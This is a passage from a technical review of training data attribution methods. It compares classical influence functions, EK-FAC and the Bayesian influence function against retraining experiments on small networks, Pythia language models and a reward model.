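| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
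| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The first three gaps account for nearly all of the difference in every neural network. The predicted changes in test loss follow the same pattern. For the ResNet-20, the Pearson correlation with the influence estimates was 0.09 for a cold start, 0.02 for a warm start and 0.81 for the PBRF. For a network with two hidden layers trained on MNIST, the correlations were −0.55, 0.22 and 0.98.

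The five gaps do not isolate the effect of singularity. The warm-start gap includes the effect of flat directions, because different starting points lead to different places on a set of minima, but it also includes the effects of separate minima and different amounts of training. The non-convergence gap could arise even in a regular model if training stopped early.

A model can be singular even when its linearisation error is small. In the squared-mean model with sample mean zero, strong damping makes the influence formula match the PBRF exactly, so the linearisation error is zero. Ordinary retraining can still move the parameters, and the formula's failure to predict that change appears in the split as a warm-start or proximity gap.

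Bae and colleagues also varied the training set-up, using a network with two hidden layers on a tenth of MNIST. More weight decay reduced all five gaps, and longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. Stronger damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but increased the proximity gap. Wider networks had smaller linearisation errors, and depth had no strong effect. Deleting a larger share of the data sharply increased the linearisation error and widened the warm-start gap.

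One further experiment removes much of the non-convergence gap without using the PBRF. It continues training twice from the same network, once with the example and once without it, and takes the difference, which cancels most of the effect of training for longer. The table compares the Pearson correlations with the influence estimates, which here used the full Hessian.

| Dataset | One warm-start run | Difference between two runs |
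|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 |

This result supports the damped formula more strongly than its agreement with the PBRF does, because neither run has a proximity penalty and both use the original labels. For these small networks, much of the apparent failure came from leaving out a control run. The result is still local, since both runs start at the trained parameters and last half as long as the original training, so it does not show how far the parameters would eventually move in nearly flat directions.

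### Noise in leave-one-out tests

*Distributional Training Data Attribution*, which treats a trained network as a random draw, argues in response to the negative results that leave-one-out tests are noisy. A low correlation between the formula's predictions and one retrained network does not refute the formula if another run on the same data would have produced a different result.

A short calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the true effects of deleting different examples have standard deviation s, and randomness in retraining adds an independent error with standard deviation σ. A perfect prediction then has an expected correlation of about

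s/√(s² + σ²)

with the measurements. If σ is ten times s, the correlation is about 0.10. Raising it to 0.9 takes an average over about 430 retrainings for each deleted example. Deleting random groups of 100 examples works better. If the effects add up, their standard deviation grows tenfold and a single retraining per group gives a correlation of about 0.71.

The ImageNet result fits this account. Epifano and colleagues also point out that deleting one example changes its weight in the average loss by about 0.0066 on Iris and 0.000016 on MNIST, so the effect of a deletion tends to shrink as datasets grow. However, a shift common to all the retrained networks does not affect a correlation, which depends only on differences between runs.

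Noise is a weaker explanation for the Iris result. Full-batch gradient descent from a fixed starting point has no random component, yet the correlation without weight decay was only 0.51. The initialisation may have been unlucky, but regularised networks also did better across the 50 repeats. More generally, the noise argument weakens the evidence against influence functions without providing evidence for them, because if even a perfect method would score 0.10, the test is of little use for judging any method.

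### Better solutions to the same equation

Even when the damped formula is the right target, a large network requires an approximate solution. The solver that Bae and colleagues used, LiSSA, replaces the inverse of a matrix A with a truncated series:

A⁻¹v ≈ (1/σ) Σₜ (I − A/σ)ᵗ v,

where σ is now a scaling constant large enough for the series to converge. Along an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue a, after T terms the sum has reached a fraction of roughly 1 − exp(−aT/σ) of its final value. Steep directions converge quickly and flat ones slowly. With damping of 0.001, σ = 100 and 5,000 terms, all values within the ranges of that study, a direction with no curvature reaches only 5% of the value in the damped formula. Truncation thus acts as extra damping in precisely the directions where singularity matters.

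The measured solver errors were nevertheless small, probably because the gradients had only small components in those directions. In the Iris experiments, the exact Hessian gave only marginally better correlations than a stochastic approximation. Numerical error therefore explains little of the disagreement in these small networks.

EK-FAC has a different source of error, because it approximates each layer's curvature matrix as a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, with corrected eigenvalues. Kreer and colleagues point out that the error from this structure remains even with unlimited data for fitting it. They describe ASTRA, a newer method that Wang, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2025. ASTRA uses EK-FAC to rescale the directions in a series like the one above, so that flat directions no longer converge so much more slowly than steep ones. It then refines the solution over hundreds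 of steps per query.

The central claim of *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, the paper on ASTRA, is that a more accurate solution to the classical equation predicts retraining better. If so, some of EK-FAC's errors are numerical and are not evidence against the equation. A comparison between EK-FAC and a Bayesian method then does not show how well the best classical estimate would have done.

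### Bayesian and classical influence on CIFAR-10

The experiment that comes closest to testing the singular account compares the local Bayesian influence function (BIF) with EK-FAC on the same network. If non-Gaussian geometry makes the classical formula inaccurate, an estimate that accounts for this geometry might predict retraining better. Kreer and colleagues expect the BIF to do well to the extent that training with stochastic gradients resembles Bayesian sampling.

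They used a ResNet-9 with 1,972,792 parameters and 47,500 CIFAR-10 images. They computed the influence of training images from an "attribution set" on all 10,000 test images. The attribution set was either the full training set or a fraction of it. They then trained 100 networks on random subsets of the attribution set, containing between 10% and 70% of its images, and computed the LDS. They repeated the whole procedure five times with different random seeds.

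The two simpler baselines were gradient similarity and TRAK, which projects the gradients onto a smaller set of random directions and weights them by an approximate inverse covariance.

The BIF and EK-FAC had similar scores, and both consistently beat the two baselines. The BIF was slightly ahead for small attribution sets. EK-FAC was slightly ahead for large ones, but the difference was within the margin of error. EK-FAC was about five times faster on this network.

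Kreer and colleagues are tempted to credit higher-order features of the loss for the BIF's lead, but they cannot rule out errors from EK-FAC's Kronecker approximation or "some other more mundane difference". EK-FAC's much weaker damping is one such difference. They also observe that the two methods agree to leading order in non-singular models, which may explain why their scores are so similar in a singular one.

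Their sweep over sampler settings gives another reason for caution. With a burn-in of 100 steps, the LDS stayed stable as long as the sampled losses converged. The grid varied the ratio of localisation strength to the weight on the data by a factor of 3,000, although some combinations diverged. If the BIF's accuracy depended on sampling the right region of a non-Gaussian posterior, one would expect the LDS to change more with the size of that region.

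The retraining is also far from the setting the theory assumes. The network used to compute the influences trained for eight epochs, but the retrained networks trained for only one, after a short warm-up on 2,500 separate images. With batches of 1,024, one epoch on the largest subsets is about 33 gradient steps. If the attribution set is a tenth of the data and each subset a tenth of that, a subset has about 475 images, so an epoch is at most one step. The BIF leads on small subsets, where the retrained networks are furthest from any minimum. This result may be useful in practice, but it can hardly show how a minimiser or a posterior responds to a change in the data.

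The usual LDS correlates predicted and measured losses across subsets for a fixed query, but the formula that Kreer and colleagues print correlates them across queries for a fixed subset. Some test images are harder than others whichever subset the network trains on, so a method could raise its score under this formula by identifying difficult images, without predicting how a subset changes the loss on any one of them.

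Scores also varied substantially between the five seeds, with those for the BIF, EK-FAC and gradient similarity rising and falling together. The paper concludes that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general do not capture the effect of individual training examples. Because the variation is shared, comparing methods within a seed is more informative than comparing their averages. The shared variation also suggests that something common to all three methods, such as the base network or the retraining noise, affects the score more than the treatment of curvature does.

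### Fine-tuning a language model

The BIF did worse in a second experiment, on Pythia-14M, a language model with about 14 million parameters. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained checkpoint on Wikipedia text, divided into 4,096 sequences of 1,024 tokens. They trained 100 models on random halves of these sequences and measured the losses on 256 other sequences.

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
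|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Local BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The BIF's score was the best result of a wide search over sampler settings, which strongly affected the score. The paper attributes the deficit to the difficulty of sampling in language models and expects better samplers to close it. Another contributing factor may be that the language-model samples vary only the attention weights, whereas fine-tuning changed all the parameters.

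The standard deviations are large compared with the differences between the methods, so whether those differences are reliable depends on what the standard deviations measure. If they measure the spread over the 100 subsets, the standard error of each average is only about 0.01, much smaller than the BIF's deficit. If they measure the spread over repeats of the whole experiment, the three methods may not differ reliably.

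The short training run again limits what we can learn about geometry from the scores. One epoch on half of the 4,096 sequences, in batches of 256, takes only eight gradient steps. Over so few small steps, an example's effect on a query depends mostly on whether their gradients point the same way. This may be why gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, scores almost as well as EK-FAC. A method that describes the loss curvature more accurately has little opportunity to show an advantage.

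### Isolating the effect of singularity

None of these experiments varies singularity while holding the other sources of error fixed. Changing the weight decay also changes the training objective. Changing the depth or width also changes the steepest curvature, the number of parameters and how well training converges. EK-FAC and the BIF differ in damping, numerical approximation and the set of weights used, as well as in how they treat non-Gaussian geometry.

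A small network such as a·tanh(bx) would allow a cleaner comparison, because one can keep the architecture, inputs and noise the same and change only the true function. One true function would give the loss isolated minima, and the other would be the zero function, for which the lines of minima cross. With only two parameters, one can compute the Hessian exactly and integrate the posterior numerically with high accuracy, so the damped formula and the local BIF could use the same γ without solver or sampling error. Retraining to convergence from several starting points, with a control run for each deletion, would remove most of the noise between runs and the effect of extra training.

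If singularity causes the failure, the damped formula should lose accuracy as the true function approaches zero, especially at minima near the crossing. This would not show that the BIF predicts retraining better. In the squared-mean model, the BIF describes the posterior correctly, but the damped formula predicts the retrained minimiser more accurately than the BIF on both sides of the singular point.

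## Influence measured during training and in language models

Retraining experiments compare finished networks, but singular learning theory also predicts that the influence of one example on another can jump, peak or change sign during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* derives this prediction and tests it in a small linear network and in language models.

### A posterior with two peaks

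Because the free energy trades off loss against λ, most of the posterior can sit in a simple region of parameter space at first and then move to a more complex region as the data grow. Suppose the complex region's loss is lower by 0.01 per example and its λ is higher by 5. Ignoring noise and smaller terms, its log odds are 0.01n − 5 log n. It holds about 7% of the posterior at 3,870 examples, half at 4,170 and 93% at 4,470, so the posterior has two peaks over this range.

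Let p be the probability of the first region, and let δᵢ and δⱼ be the differences between the two regions in the mean losses of examples i and j. The law of total covariance gives

Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = p·Cov₁(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) + (1 − p)·Cov₂(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) + p(1 − p)·δᵢδⱼ.

The first two terms average the covariances within the regions, and the last comes from the differences in mean loss between the regions. If p = ½, the covariance within each region is 0.005, and the mean losses differ by 0.4 for i and −0.2 for j, then the last term is ¼ × 0.4 × (−0.2) = −0.02 and the total covariance is −0.015. The BIF is minus the covariance, so it changes from −0.005 within each region to +0.015 across both. Giving i more weight lowers the loss on j inside either region but raises it during the transition, because it shifts probability towards the region that fits j worse. With the other numbers fixed, the sign stays reversed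 as long as each region holds more than about 7% of the posterior.

The classical formula, damped or not, follows only one peak and so misses the last term, and the local posterior can miss it too. A localising prior with γ = 500, a value used in the paper's language-model experiments, multiplies the density at distance 1 from the trained parameters by e^(−250). A short chain that starts at a checkpoint will rarely visit a second region unless that region is very close. The paper's measurements therefore probably show how the covariance within a region changes between checkpoints, and provide little evidence about the term that motivated them. The theory also describes how a posterior changes with more data, whereas the experiments follow a network as it trains for longer. The paper names this gap between Bayesian learning and gradient training as its main theoretical limitation.

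*Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) examines only the Bayesian half of the prediction. It studies mixture models, reduced-rank regression and neural networks with redundant hidden units as the inverse temperature of the posterior increases. In all three, the variance of a measured quantity, multiplied by the inverse temperature, peaks where the posterior fluctuates between competing configurations. Such peaks therefore occur in singular posteriors, but this does not show that gradient descent passes through them.

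### A network that learns about animals and plants

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* uses a small network from earlier work by Saxe and colleagues on how neural networks acquire concepts. The network learns the features of eight items, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. Each item has its own input unit, and the output lists 15 features. The network is linear, with two layers of weights and 50 hidden units. Starting from very small weights, it first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats.

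Extra weight on the dog lowers the loss on the sparrow while the network is learning to separate animals from plants, but raises it later, while the network is learning to separate mammals from birds. A simplified calculation explains the increase. Suppose the network has learned what animals share but still gives the dog and the sparrow the same output, the weighted average of their features, and the two differ only in fur and wings. With equal weights, the output is ½ for both fur and wings, and the sparrow's squared-error loss is ½(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.25. Adding a second copy of the dog changes the output to ⅔ for fur and ⅓ for wings, which raises the sparrow's loss to 0.44. This effect disappears once the network can tell the two animals apart.

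The paper measures influence over the training run in three ways. It estimates the local BIF at successive checkpoints, derives the influence analytically from the known learning dynamics of linear networks, and retrains the network without one item while tracking the loss on the others. All three methods produce influence curves with similar shapes, which peak around the times when the network begins to learn a new distinction.

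The BIF agrees with retraining partly because its plotted curves use the sampler settings that gave the highest correlation with the retraining curves. Strong localisation and small steps generally gave the highest correlations. Strong localisation also makes the local posterior closer to Gaussian, so the match does not depend on what distinguishes the BIF from the damped formula.

Another experiment removes the dog for only 100 epochs at a time, with starting points 200 epochs apart. Removing it around epoch 3,000 harmed the network's learning of the cat the most, and removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. These times match the lowest and highest points of the dog's influence on the cat. For the sparrow, the critical period came earlier. In this network, an example's effect therefore depends on when the network trains on it.

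But the experiment does not favour the BIF over the classical formula. The paper also computes the damped classical influence at each checkpoint, with both the full Hessian and the Gauss–Newton Hessian, and the same sign changes appear. Evaluating influence at several points during training is what matters in this model. Once the network fits all eight items exactly, every gradient is zero, so the damped formula gives zero for every pair.

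Sign changes over time do not even require a singular model. Take a quadratic loss with curvature 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and suppose the products of the two examples' gradient components in these directions are 1 and −0.1. If training continues from the minimum with slightly more weight on one example, the change in the query loss after time t, per unit of extra weight, is

−(1 − e^(−10t))/10 + (1 − e^(−0.1t)).

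This is negative until t is about 1.05 and then rises towards 0.9. The example helps at first and harms later, even though the minimum is unique and the posterior is exactly Gaussian.

### Tokens in language models

A language model has a separate loss for every token it predicts, so one set of posterior samples gives the influence of every token on every other. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* tracks these influences across Pythia-14M's public checkpoints. It sorts tokens into classes such as opening delimiters, closing delimiters, parts of words and induction patterns, and averages the correlations between the losses of tokens in different classes. An induction pattern is a pair of tokens that has occurred earlier in the text. Language models learn to predict such repeats with a group of attention heads called an induction circuit.

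The influence among induction tokens begins to change at about training step 128, strengthens until about step 30,000 and then weakens. Tigges and colleagues had earlier found that the induction circuit itself develops on a similar timetable. Opening and closing delimiters' influence on each other is helpful very early in training, but soon becomes harmful as the model learns to distinguish them.

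Changes in the sign of influence are easier to interpret than changes in its size. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also computes local BIFs at training checkpoints, but it does not treat absolute values from different checkpoints as comparable, because each checkpoint has its own local posterior. A rise and fall in influence could partly reflect changes in the region the sampler explores.

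The public checkpoints are too far apart to show in detail how the induction circuit forms, so the paper reports another training run of Pythia-14M, with checkpoints every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. Each test sequence consists of random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The correlation between the losses on repeated tokens in different sequences rises suddenly and peaks, while correlations that involve unrepeated tokens stay low. No two sequences share a token, so the BIF is detecting a skill that the model applies across sequences. The standard score for induction heads starts to rise slightly earlier, so the BIF gives no advance warning of the circuit.

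The most direct test of timing uses a transformer with 3 million parameters. The paper multiplies the loss on induction tokens by 4 during one 500-step window, and repeats the run with the same initial parameters and data order but a different window. Without intervention, induction heads form at around step 7,000.

| Start of the window | Effect on the induction heads |
|---|---|
| Step 0 or 1,000 | Delayed or unstable |
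| Step 2,000 | Little change in timing |
| Step 4,000 or 5,000 | Earlier, in some cases by step 5,000 |

The BIF between induction tokens in the unmodified run falls slowly for the first 2,000 steps and faster afterwards, which fits these results. But the windows that worked best are also the latest, closest to when the heads form anyway. With one run per window, the experiment cannot separate the BIF's prediction from the simpler rule that later windows work better.

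Differentiating through the training run measures more directly when an example matters. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) fixes the initial parameters and the data order, which makes training deterministic, and computes an example's total influence as an exact sum of contributions from each step. It checks the results by resuming training from a saved optimiser state with the same data order. The method needs no assumption about a posterior, but its accuracy depends on a training recipe in which small changes to the data weights have smooth effects. Keeping the contributions separate also avoids the problem, raised in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, that contributions with opposite signs can cancel when a method reports only the total.

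### Word pairs and image pairs

Kreer and colleagues examined which tokens and images the BIF connects in trained networks. In the language model Pythia-2.8B, the strongest correlations between token losses link words with related meanings, such as "she" and the French "elle", "3" and "three", and "objectives" and "goals". The results for longer texts were less clear. When they ranked 400 training sequences by their influence on a paragraph-long answer about an assistant's goals, the top sequences had no obvious connection to the answer under either the BIF or EK-FAC. Those ranked highest by the BIF mostly shared tokens with the answer, including full stops.

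For the image classifier Inception-v1, the BIF and EK-FAC chose the same most helpful training image for three of the four query images shown. They disagreed more about harmful images. The BIF's scores for the most harmful images were about a tenth the size of its scores for the most helpful ones, whereas EK-FAC's most harmful and most helpful scores were often similar in size. The two methods gave scores of opposite sign to training images of oranges when the query was a lemon, and to some training images when the query was a bird.

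Kreer and colleagues propose that both results may hold at different resolutions. Their explanation draws on how networks learn broad categories before finer distinctions. They suggest testing it by varying the sampler settings that control the resolution.

The hypothesis is plausible, but it does not require a non-Gaussian posterior. In the quadratic example above, the classical influence is +0.9 without damping and −0.04 with γ = 10, because strong damping suppresses the conflict in the flat direction and leaves only the agreement in the steep one. Two methods that use different amounts of damping can therefore give influences of opposite sign even if the Gaussian approximation is exact.

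Pairs that look related are weak evidence that influence estimates are accurate. Related images and words tend to have similar gradients, so a method that ignores curvature would also find many of these pairs. Agreement between the BIF and EK-FAC adds little evidence because both contain the same leading term. Readers also can't tell by intuition how large an influence should be, or whether deleting an image of an orange would raise or lower the loss on an image of a lemon. In Pythia-14M, the BIF also linked tokens with similar meanings or uses, but it predicted the results of fine-tuning less well than gradient similarity did.

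### Computing cost

Kreer and colleagues timed how long the BIF and EK-FAC took to compute the influence of 400 training sequences on 18 prompt-completion pairs, using Pythia models of different sizes. On the largest models, the BIF was about a hundred times faster and used a similar amount of GPU memory. EK-FAC first fits and decomposes its curvature matrices, which took up 41 GiB of disk space for Pythia-2.8B. It can then reuse them for any number of queries, whereas the BIF evaluates every training example and query again at each posterior draw. EK-FAC therefore becomes more attractive as the number of examples and queries grows, and it was faster on the small ResNet-9.

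The factor of a hundred also depends on the set-up. With 2,000 draws and 418 sequences, the BIF evaluated about 836,000 sequences, while EK-FAC used 1,000,000 texts for its fit. EK-FAC needs gradients for these texts, which take more computation than losses alone, but this explains only part of the gap. To save memory, Kreer and colleagues also had to move some of EK-FAC's work from the GPU to the slower CPU. The times leave out the search for good sampler settings, which they say can take up most of the total time. They did not retrain any models in this comparison, so it measures the speed of the estimates but not their accuracy.

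### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how a posterior average responds to a shift in the distribution of the data. The average can be the loss on a dataset, as in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), or a quantity tied to one component of a language model, as in *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026). Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, give the exact relation to the BIF. For a shift towards a single example i, the susceptibility of a quantity φ is

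−Cov(φ, ℓᵢ − L̄),

where L̄ is the mean training loss. At inverse temperature 1, this is the BIF of example i minus the average BIF of all the training examples, because the weight added to i comes from the others.

Researchers can also use this relation in reverse. They choose a desired change in some posterior averages, find the data weights that should produce it to first order, and retrain with those weights. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried this on a transformer with 3 million parameters, training four models per setting. When they removed the loss on tokens that the susceptibilities had linked to induction, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. When they multiplied that loss by 2 or 4, the heads formed earlier. These results confirm the predicted direction, but someone could have made the same prediction just by picking out repeated phrases.

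Wang and Murfet's second experiment comes closer to the two-region prediction. They trained transformers to classify strings of brackets as correctly or incorrectly nested, using data that two rules fit perfectly. One rule checks the nesting and the other only counts opening and closing brackets. When the losses are equal, the posterior should favour the rule with the smaller λ. They used susceptibilities to find strings that should raise λ for one rule more than for the other, added similar strings to the training data, and trained 100 models on each dataset. On strings that the two rules classify differently, accuracy is near 1 for models that check nesting and near 0 for models that only count.

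| Training data | Intended change | Measured change in λ | Mean accuracy on separating strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Raise λ for nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Raise λ for counting | Fell for both, more for nesting | 0.497 |

The added data changed which solution training reached, and a formula that follows a single minimum cannot describe such a change. Both shifts went in the intended direction, but the second happened for a reason the susceptibilities had not predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that the added data may have been too large a change for a linear prediction. They also say that the step from the posterior to the solutions gradient descent finds is a hypothesis.

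*Patterning in Practice* applies the method to a much larger model, a reward model built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Reward models score the answers of other language models, and they tend to score long, heavily formatted answers higher. Wang and colleagues reweighted 74,508 training comparisons to reduce this bias. Over five seeds, accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on comparisons where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, and fell by 14.0 points where the better answer did. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Reweighting by length alone worked far worse, so the susceptibilities captured more than answer length.

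The experiment shows that posterior covariances can guide retraining at this scale, but it is a poor test of their numerical accuracy. Wang and colleagues tried several settings to choose the target and the strength of the reweighting, and they warn that the linear approximation may not hold at that strength. To first order, the chosen weights should have lowered the loss by about 1 on comparisons with matched styles and by about 2 on the hardest ones. Falls that large are implausible because the loss cannot go below zero and random guessing gives a loss of only 0.69. The weights also improved Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters without being recalculated, so they seem to capture properties of the training data that do not depend on the exact geometry around one set of trained parameters.
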